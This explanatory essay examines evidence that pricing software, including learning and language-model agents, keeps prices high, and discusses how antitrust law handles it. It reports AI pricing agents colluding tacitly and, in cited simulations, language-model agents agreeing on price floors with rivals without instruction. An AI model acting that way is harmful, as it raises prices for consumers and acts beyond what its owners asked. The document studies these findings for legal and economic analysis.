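Clark and Ershov (2023), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, describe three obstacles to finding evidence of collusion in real markets. Firms seldom disclose which software sets their prices or when they installed it. Adopters also differ from other firms. A capable manager may both buy software earlier and run the business better, so a simple comparison of adopters with other firms partly reflects differences in management. Finally, software may raise profits by predicting demand better, which would help even a seller with no competitors.

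Costs also make collusion harder to identify, because they change at the same time as prices. A shop that charges 5 per cent more than last year may simply be paying its supplier more.

Petrol markets avoid some of these problems. A station's main cost is the wholesale price of fuel, which researchers can look up, and every German station has to report a price change within a minute. The authorities introduced this rule in 2013 because they were worried about tacit collusion and wanted drivers to find cheap petrol more easily. But the same reports let a competitor's program detect a price cut almost at once.

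### German petrol stations

Assad, Clark and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, used these reports to study 16,027 stations from January 2016 to December 2018. They did not know which stations used pricing software, so they looked for sudden changes in how each station set its prices. They measured how often the station changed its price, how large the changes were, and how long it took to respond when a nearby rival changed its price. For each measure, they found the week in which the station's behaviour changed most sharply. They classed the station as an adopter if these changes occurred in at least two measures within four weeks.

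This gave 3,323 adopters, about a fifth of all stations. More than half changed in the spring or summer of 2017. According to a German trade magazine, software from the Danish company a2i Systems became available that summer. The timing supports the method, but a2i told the researchers that it had never been active in Germany.

The changes in behaviour were modest. Stations with a break in the number of price changes went from 6 a day to 9. Those with a break in response time went from taking 64 minutes to react to a rival to taking 54. Pricing software could react within a minute or two, so some of these stations may only have changed their routine.

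Adopters were more often in densely populated areas and faced more competitors. To separate the software's effect from such differences, Assad and colleagues used an instrument, a variable that makes a station more likely to adopt but should not affect its margin in any other way. Their instrument was the share of the brand's other stations that had adopted. Head offices often train staff and subsidise new equipment, and they are unlikely to choose software because of conditions at one station. When the share was 10 percentage points higher, a station's probability of adopting was about 6.5 points higher.

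The average margin over the wholesale price, after tax, was 8.3 cents a litre. Assad and colleagues treated each postcode as a local market and estimated these changes after adoption:

| Stations | Who adopted | Change in margin (cents a litre) | Change in per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | The station itself | +0.8 | +9 |
| No competitor in the postcode | The station itself | +0.3 | Not clearly different from zero |
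| At least one competitor | The station itself | +0.9 | +11 |
| Two in the postcode | One of them | −0.8 | Not clearly different from zero |
| Two in the postcode | Both | +3.2 | +38 |

A local monopolist can benefit from better forecasts but has no competition to weaken. Assad and colleagues therefore take the difference between monopolists and other stations as a sign that the software affected competition. This is weak evidence on its own, because the estimate for monopolists is so imprecise that the true figure could also be 0.9 cents. The evidence from two-station markets is more convincing. Better forecasts should raise a station's margin whether or not its neighbour has similar software, but margins rose only when both stations had it.

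The size of that rise is uncertain. The estimate comes from about 100 markets, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 1 to 5.5 cents, and it has changed between versions of the study. An early working paper listed under Assad reported 28 per cent, and Clark and Ershov's 2023 summary reported almost 40 per cent for markets with two or three stations. The marketing research institute MSI (2024) gave 30 per cent when it announced a talk by Ershov. The pattern has been more stable, and in the version that Assad and colleagues published in 2024, margins in these small markets again rose only where every station had adopted.

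A more serious weakness is that the result depends on the instrument. Without it, Assad and colleagues found that adoption had almost no effect on margins. They reasonably attribute this to differences between adopters and other stations. But the instrument is valid only if a head office affects margins through the software alone. If a brand installed the software and also told its stations to aim for higher margins, the software's estimated effect would include the effect of that instruction.

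As a check, the researchers replaced the brand's adoption with the quality of local broadband, since the software needs a good connection. The estimated effect on individual stations was similar or somewhat larger. But their broadband data were too coarse to repeat the check in two-station markets, where they had found the largest effect.

### What the delay suggests

Where both stations adopted, margins rose slowly, while the stations began to match each other's price cuts much sooner:

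| Time since both adopted | Change in margin (cents a litre) | Change in probability of matching a cut within five minutes (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 6 months | +0.6 | +6 |
| 7 to 12 months | +1.2 | +8 |
| Over 12 months | +3.9 | +23 |

Only the last of the three margin estimates is statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. Assad and colleagues interpret the delay as a sign that the programs learned to collude tacitly, which would have taken time. They argue that programs that were merely bad at competing would have charged too much from the start. They also point out that profits in Calvano and colleagues' simulations hardly changed for the first 500,000 rounds.

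That comparison is loose because half a million rounds fit into a year only if each lasts about a minute, and adopting stations changed their prices only about nine times a day, or some 3,300 times a year. If their software learned to collude, it either needed far less experience than a Q-learning agent or had first trained on older data.

Faulty learning can also take time to raise prices. Hansen and colleagues' agents, for example, came to favour high prices only as misleading results accumulated. The delay suggests that something was adjusting, but it does not distinguish learning to retaliate from faulty learning. The owners might also have changed the settings as they came to trust the software, although one supplier reports that 80 to 90 per cent of owners leave its default operation unchanged.

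The way stations responded to each other is better evidence of collusion. Over the whole period after both had adopted, a station was 18 percentage points more likely to answer a price cut with a cut of its own within five minutes. It was no more likely to follow a price increase. There is weaker evidence that the usually more expensive station stopped undercutting its neighbour. If a rival matches every cut within minutes, a cut wins few customers, so neither station has much reason to try one.

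This could be a reward-punishment scheme, but it could equally be a matching rule that somebody wrote. For example, Shell promised in 2015 to match the lowest nearby price for customers with its loyalty card, although the main results do not change when Shell's stations are left out.

Assad and colleagues did not know whether the software learned in a way that could lead to collusion. Suppliers advertise artificial intelligence, and a2i has published a description of a program whose neural network takes rivals' prices as input. The description does not mention exploration, and the researchers think the program sounds closer to passive learning from past results than to Q-learning. In theory, passive learners that choose the best price only for the current round cannot reach a collusive equilibrium. The researchers also did not know whether neighbouring stations used the same supplier. A shared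 supplier might have linked their prices directly.

### Raising prices without learning

Some pricing programs raise prices because people designed them to. Musolff's *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion* examines online sellers that began to use repricing tools. At first, adopters cut their prices by about 17 per cent, and market prices fell by about 10 per cent. To avoid such price wars, companies that make these tools developed "resetting" strategies, which regularly raise a seller's price in the hope that competitors will follow.

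Suppose two sellers offer the same product, and each uses a program that undercuts the other by one cent but never goes below $20. The price soon falls to $20. If one program then raises its price to $30 overnight, the other moves to $29.99. They start undercutting each other again, but both sellers earn more until the price is back at $20. The increase costs the first seller little, because its rival's program reacts quickly and few customers buy in the meantime.

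Musolff found that resets lead competitors to raise their prices. In the accompanying model, prices fall while sellers are adopting the tools but later rise sharply, and when some pairs of programs compete, their average price reaches the monopoly level.

Klein's Q-learning agents produced similar cycles by trial and error, but *Algorithmic and Human Collusion* (Werner, 2025) describes the sellers' tools that Musolff studied as rule-based. Musolff's study is therefore evidence that software can help sellers escape a price war, but not that agents can learn to do so on their own.

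Prices can also rise simply because some sellers change theirs faster than others. Brown and MacKay (2021), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, collected hourly prices from five large online retailers, including more than three million for seven brands of allergy medicine. Each retailer changed its prices at regular intervals, but some did so more often than others. The faster ones appeared to use automatic rules that responded to rivals' prices.

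In Brown and MacKay's model, a slow retailer knows that a faster one will respond before the slow one can change its price again. For example, suppose that in the standard two-seller market from the simulations, one seller has to keep its price for a week, while the other can change its price at any time and always picks the most profitable response.

| | Slow seller's price | Fast seller's price | Slow seller's profit | Fast seller's profit |
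|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both choose at the same time | 1.47 | 1.47 | 0.223 | 0.223 |
| The fast seller responds to the slow one | 1.64 | 1.54 | 0.237 | 0.295 |

If the slow seller lowered its price to 1.47, the fast one would lower its price too, so the cut would win fewer customers than it would from a rival with a fixed price. The slow seller therefore earns more by charging 1.64, which lets the fast one charge more as well. The profit gain is about 0.38, although the fast seller only picks its best price each time and never punishes its rival. Buyers pay more than in ordinary Bertrand competition, but this is not collusion in the narrow sense.

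MacKay and Weinstein (2022) point out in *Dynamic Pricing Algorithms, Consumer Harm, and Regulatory Response* that one firm with better technology is enough to start this process. The published version of Brown and MacKay's study adds that simple pricing algorithms can make mergers raise prices more than they otherwise would. Brown and MacKay inferred the retailers' rules from the prices the retailers charged, without observing the software, and their explanation does not require the software to learn.

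Assad and colleagues tested whether unequal speed could explain the German results. If it did, a station without the software should have earned higher margins once its neighbour adopted it. Its margins did not change, so unequal speed is probably not the explanation. But the test does not rule out the possibility that both stations in a pair matched price cuts immediately. Two simple matching rules could discourage undercutting as effectively as two learning agents.

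### Lower prices and higher markups

Pricing software does not always make products more expensive. Zhao and Berman (2025), in *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms*, study online sellers that also compete for advertising. In slides on the study, Zhao concludes that algorithms can benefit consumers who consider only a few products, and reports supporting evidence from Amazon. But prices rise when shoppers compare many products, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Why AI Pricing Doesn't Always Drive Prices Higher*.

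Banchio and Skrzypacz's agents learned to bid low in auctions. If sellers' programs learn to bid less for advertising, sellers have lower costs and may pass some of the savings on to buyers, which could explain why prices sometimes fall. Zhao inferred the use of algorithms from how closely prices moved together, so this study also does not establish which sellers had learning software.

Adams, Fang, Liu and Wang (2026) used job advertisements to look for adoption of AI pricing across the economy. Jobs that combine pricing with AI skills have become much more common, and markups, the amounts by which prices exceed costs, have grown faster at firms that advertise such jobs.

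Job advertisements for AI pricing specialists are useful evidence that AI pricing is spreading, but weak evidence about collusion. Successful firms with rising markups can more easily afford specialists, and those specialists may raise markups by learning what customers will pay, without affecting how rivals compete. The advertisements also don't show whether a firm's pricing program learns from its own prices.

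### Programs compared with people

Human managers can also collude tacitly, so a fair test of pricing software compares its prices with those people would have charged. The German stations' margin of 8.3 cents may already have been above the competitive level, because the authorities suspected tacit collusion before the stations adopted the software.

Werner made this comparison in a laboratory experiment and trained the software, so it was known to learn. Two or three sellers offer identical products that cost nothing to make, and 60 simulated buyers buy from the cheapest seller if its price is no higher than 4. Sellers choose whole-number prices from 0 to 5. Werner uses 1 as the competitive price, and the monopoly price is 4.

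A total of 313 people took part. Those who set prices played three games of 25, 17 and 11 rounds, with new competitors each time. In mixed markets, they faced a Q-learning agent whose strategy was fixed after training. The table gives the average market price, measured over all three games for markets with people and after training for markets with only agents.

| | No agents | One agent | Two agents | Three agents |
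|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two sellers | 2.48 | 2.61 | 3.97 | |
| Three sellers | 1.86 | 1.32 | 2.48 | 2.26 |

With two sellers, replacing one person with an agent had no clear effect on the price, but replacing both raised it almost to the monopoly level. This matches the German finding that margins rose only when both stations adopted pricing algorithms. With three sellers, one agent competing against two people lowered prices.

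People also improved with practice. In markets with two people, the average price rose from 2.14 in the first game to 2.84 in the last, still far below the agents' price. In markets with three people, it rose from 1.57 to 2.40, about the same as for three agents. This last comparison used only seven independent groups of people, so it could easily miss a moderate difference.

The agent's strategy explains much of what happened in the mixed markets. It charges 4 if everyone charged 4 or everyone charged 1 in the last round, and otherwise it usually charges 1. A person can exploit this by charging 3 when the agent charges 4, then charging 1 when the agent does, which makes it return to 4.

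Exploiting one agent this way earns 180 and 30 in alternate rounds, an average of 105, while cooperating by charging 4 throughout earns 120 a round. Against two agents, exploitation earns 180 and 20, an average of 100, while cooperating earns 80. A third seller therefore makes exploitation more attractive. By the last game, an estimated 61 per cent of people cooperated with a single agent and 48 per cent with two, while 29 per cent exploited the agents in both cases. When two people faced one agent, they also had to coordinate with each other, and most failed.

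Werner chose this agent from many trained ones for its high profit, its ability to return to high prices after a price cut, and its resistance to exploitation. Werner used the same training settings for the markets with only agents. With other settings, two agents still usually learned to charge high prices. In markets with three sellers, however, 53 per cent of agents across all settings learned to charge a price of 1. A firm that trained its agent less carefully might therefore get a much more competitive one.

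The participants were also volunteers who played for about half an hour, not managers with years of experience in one market. Doubling the number of games did not change the main comparison, but professional managers may still be better than the volunteers at keeping prices high.

Werner also gives reasons to think that real sellers use learning software. Researchers at the Chinese retailer Alibaba have described a pricing system that uses a form of Q-learning, and the suppliers of 27 per cent of the third-party pricing tools in one survey claimed that their tools learn by themselves. The suppliers' claims may not be accurate, however, and a tool that learns about demand may not learn how rivals respond.

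### No field studies of language models yet

Nobody has published a field study that measures how LLM pricing agents affect prices, and the methods from the German study may not work well for such agents. An LLM agent could keep prices high without changing them more often or reacting faster, so a search for sudden changes in the frequency or speed of price changes might miss it. It might also raise prices within weeks, since Fish and colleagues' agents needed no more than 300 rounds. By Assad and colleagues' reasoning, such a quick rise would count as a failure to compete, even if the model had learned from its training texts to avoid price wars. To distinguish between these two explanations, researchers would need the firms' prompts, adoption dates and sales data, as well as their prices.

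## Why antitrust law looks for an agreement, and what that leaves out

The data on German petrol stations did not show what the pricing software did. Even if an investigator could prove that two stations' programs kept margins high by responding to every price cut, the stations would probably not have broken American law. The main American law against cartels prohibits agreements, and two programs that have learned to respond to each other have not made one, at least as courts now use the word.

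### The American test

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, passed in 1890, prohibits every "contract, combination … or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". Every contract restrains trade a little, so courts apply the section only to unreasonable restraints. A customer who sues must therefore show that the sellers had an agreement and that it restricted competition unreasonably.

In a price-fixing case, the restriction on competition is easy to establish, but it is hard to show that the sellers acted together. Courts judge most agreements by the "rule of reason", which weighs the harm to competition against the benefits. But they treat price-fixing between competitors as illegal per se, so a customer who sues does not have to prove that prices rose. The customer still has to show that the sellers acted together, and high prices alone are not enough. Section 2 of the Sherman Act, which deals with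 monopolies, rarely helps, because a seller with an equally strong rival usually has too little market power.

Cartel members seldom leave written agreements, so plaintiffs mostly rely on circumstantial evidence, usually starting with parallel conduct, such as several sellers raising prices together. According to Faegre Drinker's *If It Takes Two to Tango, Do They Conspire?* (2007), the Supreme Court's early rulings implied that parallel conduct alone could sometimes prove a conspiracy, but the Court retreated from this in 1954. Conscious parallelism, in which rivals knowingly price alike without agreeing to, is now lawful by itself.

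A plaintiff must therefore add what lawyers call plus factors. The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, listed three kinds in its ruling on hotel prices, *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc.* (2026): a motive to fix prices, conduct against the seller's own interests, and signs of a traditional conspiracy, such as exchanged assurances. In a market with few sellers, the first two may prove little, because every seller wants high prices and a seller that expects its rival to match a price cut has good reason not to make one.

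The plaintiff needs some of this evidence at the start. In the leading case, *Bell Atlantic Corp. v. Twombly* (Souter, 2007), customers accused regional telephone companies of agreeing to stay out of each other's territories. The Supreme Court said that a complaint must contain enough facts, assumed to be true, to make an agreement plausible, though not necessarily probable. Conduct that could just as well be independent is not enough, so the Court held that the complaint should be dismissed.

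A complaint that passes this test leads to discovery, in which each side must hand over documents. Souter worried about the expense of discovery, which can be up to 90 per cent of the cost of a lawsuit, and about firms settling weak claims to avoid it. To reach a trial, the plaintiff must then meet a higher standard, with evidence that tends to rule out independent action. When software sets the prices, outsiders usually cannot learn what the program does until discovery, but they have to describe a plausible agreement to get that far.

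The word "tacit" also causes confusion. Souter says the crucial question is whether conduct comes from independent decisions or from "an agreement, tacit or express", so a tacit agreement is illegal, but tacit collusion in the economists' sense is not. Two shopkeepers have a tacit agreement if one proposes a price and the other nods, because each has made a commitment to the other, but not if each merely predicts that the other will respond to a price cut. It is hard to say what would count as assent between two pricing algorithms that each rely on a table of estimated profits.

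### Why courts do not order firms to compete

Between 2005 and 2008, four American mobile networks raised the price of a text message from as little as 2 cents to 20, while their costs were falling. Customers sued, and after three years of discovery their best evidence was an email in which a T-Mobile executive called a price increase "colusive". Posner (2015) rejected their appeal in *In re Text Messaging Antitrust Litigation*. The networks may well have colluded tacitly, but the Sherman Act does not require firms to compete on price.

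Posner argues that if tacit collusion were illegal, a seller forbidden to match its rivals' prices might have to prove that its price covers only its costs and a reasonable profit. Courts would then end up regulating prices, as governments once did for public utilities. A new competitor that charged the going rate would also break the law, which could discourage firms from entering markets that need more competition.

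The standard two-seller market from the simulations shows how hard such an order would be to write. Suppose both sellers charge the monopoly price of 1.92. Ordering each to maximize its profit in the current round would bring them down to 1.66, still well above the competitive price of 1.47. To order the competitive price, a court would have to know the sellers' costs and how buyers respond to prices, and it would have to revise the figure whenever either changed.

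An order to ignore rivals' prices would be no better. Managers cannot forget prices they have seen, and a shop that may not respond to its rivals cannot undercut them. The order would be enforceable for software, because an owner can remove rivals' prices from the data a program receives. Removing them roughly halved the price increase among Bichler and colleagues' language-model agents, but Hansen and colleagues' agents reached high prices without ever seeing a rival's price, so for some programs the order would have no effect.

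### Two appeals about hotel rooms

The first two American appeals about pricing algorithms concerned software sold by Cendyn, a hotel technology company. Its main product, GuestRev, receives a hotel's prices and bookings continuously and recommends room rates at least once a day.

Guests sued several hotels on the Las Vegas Strip that had adopted the software over about a decade. In *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC* (Bea, 2025), the Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, upheld the dismissal of the case. By then the guests had dropped their claim that the hotels agreed among themselves to use the software and follow its advice. They argued instead that the hotels' separate licences, taken together, had raised prices.

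Bea answers that the licences required the hotels to pay for the software but not to charge the prices it recommended. Suppose several hotels hire the same market researcher, who finds that guests like to sleep late after a night in the casino. Each hotel may start charging for a later check-out, but each still has as much reason to compete with the others for guests. Bea adds that setting prices to maximise profit is "how one competes".

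The simulations cast doubt on this part of the reasoning. In Cao and Hu's model, prices can rise because the advice given to both sellers moves together, even though each seller could always gain by undercutting the other. Sellers may therefore not compete even when they have an incentive to. But the legal conclusion depends on whether an agreement restrained the hotels, not on whether that incentive leads to competition, and the guests had given up the claim that the hotels had an agreement with each other.

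The opinion leaves two questions open in footnotes. The result might change if Cendyn shared one hotel's confidential information with another. The court also did not decide whether a firm restrains trade when it gives someone else binding control over its prices. That question matters more as owners let agents set prices without approving them first.

In October 2025 the American Antitrust Institute urged the Ninth Circuit to rehear the case, stressing that the software used the hotels' non-public data (*AAI Asks En Banc Ninth Circuit to Reconsider Panel's Algorithmic Collusion Opinion*, 2025). The court declined that December (Mealey's, *9th Circuit Says No Dice To AI Casino Hotel Pricing Antitrust Rehearing*, 2025), and the Supreme Court refused to review the case on 20 April 2026. Such a refusal does not mean the Supreme Court agrees with the ruling.

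On 29 July 2026, the Third Circuit reached the opposite result for six casino-hotels in Atlantic City.

| | Las Vegas | Atlantic City |
|---|---|---|
| Claim on appeal | Separate licences raised prices | The hotels agreed on prices through the software |
| Confidential data | No claim that one hotel's data shaped another's recommendations | Allegedly pooled to produce every hotel's recommendations |
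| Recommendations followed | 90% of the time, according to Cendyn's marketing | Allegedly 90% of the time |
| Overriding a recommendation | Required permission | Allegedly only for "need and extreme circumstances", with hotels scored on how often they did it |
| Result | Dismissal upheld | Dismissal reversed |

The Atlantic City guests alleged a hub-and-spoke conspiracy, with Cendyn as the hub and the hotels as the spokes. Such a conspiracy also needs a rim, an agreement among the competitors. The trial judge had found none, partly because the hotels adopted the software over 14 years and could reject its recommendations. According to Holland & Knight (2026), the judge also thought that the guests' complaint went to "rather extraordinary lengths" to imply, without clearly saying, that the hotels' data were pooled.

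The Third Circuit found the same complaint clear enough. Guests cannot explain how secret software works before discovery, so the court did not require them to. The staggered adoption did not matter much either, because the parallel conduct was what the hotels did once they were all using the software. From 2017 to 2019, their occupancy allegedly fell by 8 per cent while their revenue from rooms rose by 22 per cent. In 2022, they allegedly rented 5 per cent fewer rooms than in 2019 and charged 25 per cent more for them. The 25 per cent increase is less striking given that consumer prices in general rose by about 14 per cent over those three years.

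The court cited as plus factors the hotels' years of financial trouble, which it saw as a motive, and the exchange of private data. It also noted that these hotels earn most of their money from gambling, so an empty room means lost gambling revenue as well as a lost room charge. Keeping rates high while rooms stood empty therefore seemed to be against their interests. A former Cendyn executive had also allegedly advised hotels to avoid a "race to the bottom".

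In this account, the hotels are connected because each allegedly understood that its rivals were also supplying private data, that everyone's recommendations were built on those data, and that the others would not undercut it. The right to override a recommendation did not defeat the claim, because competitors who agree on prices are fixing them even if they do not always charge those prices.

The opinion closes with a comparison by Maureen Ohlhausen, a former acting chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). In her example, a man named Bob collects confidential pricing plans from every firm in a market and then tells them all what to charge. If Bob isn't allowed to do this, an algorithm probably isn't either. The comparison fits a service that pools private data well, but it doesn't cover a market in which each firm uses its own algorithm that sees only public prices.

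The experiments suggest at least two explanations for the high room rates other than collusion, though the court could think of none. The software may have predicted that rivals would match a price cut, or it may never have learned that a cut would be profitable. Neither explanation requires an agreement between hotels. The guests did not have to rule out these explanations in their complaint, but they will have to address them later.

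The ruling only allows the claim to proceed. The Third Circuit said that it drew no conclusions about how the software works and that the guests would face a higher burden at the next stage. If discovery shows that Cendyn never used one hotel's private data to advise another, the guests will lose much of their case. That could happen, because the Las Vegas guests sued over the same products and did not allege that hotels' private data was pooled.

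Lawyers disagree about whether the two rulings conflict. Goerlich, Powell and colleagues (2026), in *Third Circuit Reinstates Algorithmic Price-Fixing Claims Against Casino-Hotels*, see an arguable split that might interest the Supreme Court, and they expected the hotels to ask for review. No such request seems to have been reported by early December 2026. Arnold & Porter's *Leaving Las Vegas* (2026) considers the rulings largely compatible, since the Atlantic City complaint included allegations missing from the Las Vegas one. This reading seems better, because the Ninth Circuit said that data-sharing might change its answer and never ruled on the hub-and-spoke claim.

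### RealPage

Private data are also central to the lawsuits against RealPage, the company whose software recommends rents to landlords. In 2023, a federal judge in Tennessee let tenants' main claims proceed. The judge found it most persuasive that each landlord gave RealPage its private data knowing that competitors did the same and that the company would use all of it to recommend rents. The Justice Department filed its own case in August 2024. It has also supported the plaintiffs in both hotel cases, and Goerlich and colleagues point out that its position has been the same under Presidents Biden and Trump.

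In November 2025, the Justice Department and RealPage proposed a settlement. Under its terms, RealPage's software may no longer use competitors' private data when recommending rents. RealPage may train its models on such data only if the data are at least a year old. It must also change features that discouraged landlords from lowering rents, and accept a court-appointed monitor. RealPage did not admit wrongdoing.

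The other cases continue. Law360's *Judge Rejects Updated AG Bid To Join RealPage Deal Talks* reports that the Tennessee judge will consider state attorneys general's objections to a possible settlement with tenants but will not let the states join the negotiations. In the District of Columbia's case, the judge has cancelled the jury trial date of 29 March 2027, according to Law360's *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed*. Among similar lawsuits, Arnold & Porter list a 2024 ruling that let a claim against Yardi, another supplier of rental software, proceed as per se price-fixing, and a March 2026 ruling that dismissed a case against the travel-technology company Amadeus.

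The settlement restricts the sources of RealPage's data but does not cap rents. It would not cover landlords whose separate programs tracked only advertised rents, even if those programs learned to keep rents just as high.

### Two shops with separate agents

Suppose two shops sell similar products in the standard market. Each buys a learning agent from a different supplier, tells it to maximise profit, and gives it only public prices. The owners have never spoken. After some months both shops charge 1.78, about 21 per cent above the competitive price, and earn about 45 per cent more than they would under competition. If either shop cut its price, the other shop's agent would cut its price too.

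No agreement is visible. Each owner has a contract with a supplier, but like the hotels' licences, it does not restrict what the shop may charge. Treating the agents as people who could agree with each other would not make the shops' conduct illegal either. If two human managers watched each other's prices and expected retaliation in the same way, a court would call it conscious parallelism, which is legal.

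Plus factors might even point to the wrong programs. An agent that avoids cutting its price because its rival would respond is acting sensibly, so it looks like an ordinary seller in a market with few competitors. But some of Asker and colleagues' agents never learned that a small price cut would have roughly doubled their profit. A firm that passes up that much profit with no retaliation to fear seems to be acting against its interests, which courts treat as a sign of conspiracy. That inference assumes the seller knows what it is giving up, which isn't true of a poor learner.

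Sudden price changes can also mislead. Both sides in the telephone case accepted that a complex, unprecedented change in pricing would suggest a conspiracy if several competitors made it at the same moment for no other visible reason. But a supplier that updates all its customers' pricing agents on the same night could cause such a change without any agreement among the customers.

Intent is also missing. Since a 1978 Supreme Court ruling, the Justice Department has had to prove criminal intent when it prosecutes price-fixing as a crime. A civil plaintiff doesn't have to prove that the sellers wanted to harm anyone, but must show what courts often call a "conscious commitment to a common scheme". An owner who asked a pricing agent only for profit has made no such commitment to the other shop.

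An owner's knowledge is more promising for a plaintiff, but the law tolerates conscious parallelism as well as blind parallelism. Suppose an owner sees in the records that the rival matches every price cut and that prices have stayed at 1.78 for months, and keeps the agent. The owner can no longer plead ignorance, but now knows only that the two shops are colluding tacitly, which Posner holds to be lawful. Even if both owners notice, each is still only predicting what the other will do.

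A small additional fact can change the answer:

| Additional fact | Likely result under Section 1 |
|---|---|
| Both owners notice the pattern and keep their agents | Lawful |
| The agents come from one supplier but use only public prices | Lawful, going by the Las Vegas ruling |
| The supplier pools the shops' private data, and both owners know it and nearly always follow its advice | A claim can probably proceed, going by the Atlantic City ruling |
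| One owner offers to leave its agent alone if the other does the same, and the other accepts | An agreement, illegal per se |
| The agents message each other and settle on a minimum price | Depends on whether the messages count as the owners' own |

In most of these rows, attribution is easy. A price that a shop's program sets is the shop's price, just as if an employee had typed it in. But attribution only establishes who acted. If the act is charging 1.78 while expecting a rival to do the same, then the shop has colluded tacitly, which is lawful.

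In the last row, it matters whether the law attributes an agent's conduct to the company using it. Language-model agents have agreed on price floors in simulations without being told to. A company is usually liable if its employees make such an agreement in the course of their work, even if its managers forbade it. Courts have not settled whether the same holds for a program.

Contract law suggests that software agents should be treated as capable of making an agreement. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every American state has adopted, two programs can form a binding contract even if no person knew of or reviewed what they did. A firm that lets its agent order stock under this rule would have difficulty arguing that the same agent could not make an agreement with a competitor. The firm could still argue that it never consciously committed itself to anything, and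 no statute on electronic contracts resolves that issue.

### What an agent's written reasoning would prove

Language-model agents often write down plans, which a plaintiff would request in discovery, but the T-Mobile email shows that these might prove little. In it, an executive described a price increase as collusive. Posner read this as a complaint about tacit collusion rather than an admission of an agreement, because the same executive had written in an earlier email that T-Mobile did not have to follow its competitors. Someone who knew of an agreement would be unlikely to write that.

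A typical plan by one of Fish and colleagues' agents to avoid a price war would probably fare no better, because it shows an agent predicting how a rival will react. It may even help the owner, because it records a reason for the high price that requires no agreement. A note that a competitor has accepted a minimum price would be much more damaging, since it describes an exchange of promises and a plaintiff could compare it with the messages.

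Neither kind of note is fully reliable. One of Fish and colleagues' agents did not follow its own pricing advice, and the plans the researchers implanted changed prices only slightly. A court that assumed the notes caused a firm's prices could blame or excuse the firm because of notes that had little effect on them.

The notes are better evidence of what the owner knew. If an employee reads every week that the agent is holding its price because the rival is holding too, the firm cannot claim to be surprised. This may not matter under Section 1, for the reasons above, but it could matter under laws that take purpose into account. The risk of creating such evidence also gives firms a reason not to read or save the notes. Fish and colleagues' agents rewrote their files every round, so earlier versions survive only if someone keeps them. American firms must preserve relevant records once they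 expect a lawsuit, but if a firm never suspected its agent, the earlier versions might already be gone by then.

### European and British law

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits "concerted practices" as well as agreements. In a concerted practice, firms knowingly replace the risks of competition with practical cooperation, without going as far as an agreement. The EU's highest court has long held that firms may adapt intelligently to what their competitors do, but may not make direct or indirect contact that reduces uncertainty about each other's plans. In a 1993 case about wood pulp, the court held that parallel prices prove a concerted practice only if there is no other plausible explanation for them.

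The two shops would also escape Article 101, because their agents only react to public prices. But once there is some contact, EU law requires less than American law to find collusion. In the *Eturas* case of 2016, the administrator of a Lithuanian travel-booking system sent the agencies that used it a message announcing a cap on discounts. The court held that agencies that knew of the message could be presumed to have taken part unless they objected publicly, reported it or rebutted the presumption in some other way. Likewise, if a supplier announced that its customers' agents would no longer undercut each other, a shop owner who knew of this and stayed silent would risk being presumed to have taken part.

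Under another 2016 judgment, *VM Remonts*, a firm can be liable for an independent contractor's concerted practice if the firm controlled the contractor, knew of the anticompetitive aims and wanted to contribute to them, or could reasonably have foreseen them and accepted the risk. The foreseeability test is demanding for owners of pricing agents, because such agents have raised prices in many published experiments. But the contractor in that case had dealings with competitors, and a firm cannot be liable for its agent's concerted practice if the agent has not engaged in one.

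Article 102, which prohibits the abuse of a dominant position, comes closer to covering tacit collusion because several firms can be collectively dominant without an agreement. EU judges set out the conditions in a 2002 merger case: the firms can monitor each other, they have a credible way to deter cheating, and outsiders cannot upset the arrangement. These conditions closely resemble a reward-punishment scheme. But dominance is not itself illegal, so an authority would also have to prove an abuse. If the abuse was an unfairly high price, the authority would have to say what a fair price was, the task Posner thinks courts should avoid.

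The United Kingdom has almost the same two prohibitions, and its courts usually follow EU case law from before 2021. Section 1 has no close equivalent to the UK's market investigations, in which the authorities can examine whether features of a market harm competition and impose remedies without finding that anyone broke the law. In 2014, after a two-year investigation, they concluded that the three largest cement producers in Great Britain were coordinating, and required one of them to sell a plant to a new competitor.

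That remedy changes the market and lets competition set the price, so nobody has to decide what price is lawful. It would suit a national market with a few large sellers better than two shops, because such an investigation costs too much to repeat for every street or product.

### Section 5 of the FTC Act

One provision of American law, Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, does not require an agreement. It prohibits "unfair methods of competition", and the FTC has used it against firms that invited a competitor to collude and were turned down. Only the FTC can enforce it, so customers cannot use it to sue for damages.

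A 1984 appeals court decision limits the FTC's power to challenge conduct that involves no agreement. The FTC had ordered four makers of a lead additive for petrol to stop practices that made it easier to match each other's prices, such as announcing price increases well in advance. The companies had adopted these practices independently, and the court overturned the order. It held that without an agreement, the FTC has to show some sign of oppressive conduct, such as an anticompetitive purpose or the lack of a legitimate business reason.

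Most owners of pricing agents could easily meet that test, because software saves work and follows demand better than a person can. An owner who sees the pattern and keeps the agent is in a weaker position. An owner who chooses an agent because it is good at holding prices up against a rival's agent is in a still weaker one, because that comes close to an anticompetitive purpose. The owner's knowledge therefore could decide a case under Section 5, though it changes little under Section 1, and the agent's notes would be important evidence of it. In a 2022 policy statement, the FTC named practices that facilitate tacit coordination as possible violations, but policy statements do not bind the courts.

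An FTC order also fits the problem fairly well because it requires a firm to stop a practice without punishing it for the past, which seems appropriate when nobody intended the harm. But the FTC would still have to specify the practice.

### Whether the present law is enough

Those who think that present law suffices can point to the hotel and rental cases, in which courts and the Justice Department have applied a statute from 1890 to pricing software without new legislation. The Third Circuit says the law's aim is still to preserve "independent centers of decision-making". On this view, the two shops are such centres, and since the law has always let sellers watch and match each other's prices, replacing a manager with a program makes no legal difference. A broader rule might also punish firms for using software that makes them more efficient, and nobody has yet shown that learning agents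 have colluded on their own in a real market.

Critics reply that the law's tolerance of tacit collusion depended on its being difficult. In a 1993 opinion, the Supreme Court said that sellers who try it must rely on uncertain and ambiguous signals. Software may remove much of that difficulty. In Werner's laboratory experiment, pairs of trained agents charged far more than pairs of people did. If such results carry over to real markets, the same legal rule would permit much more harm than it did when people set the prices.

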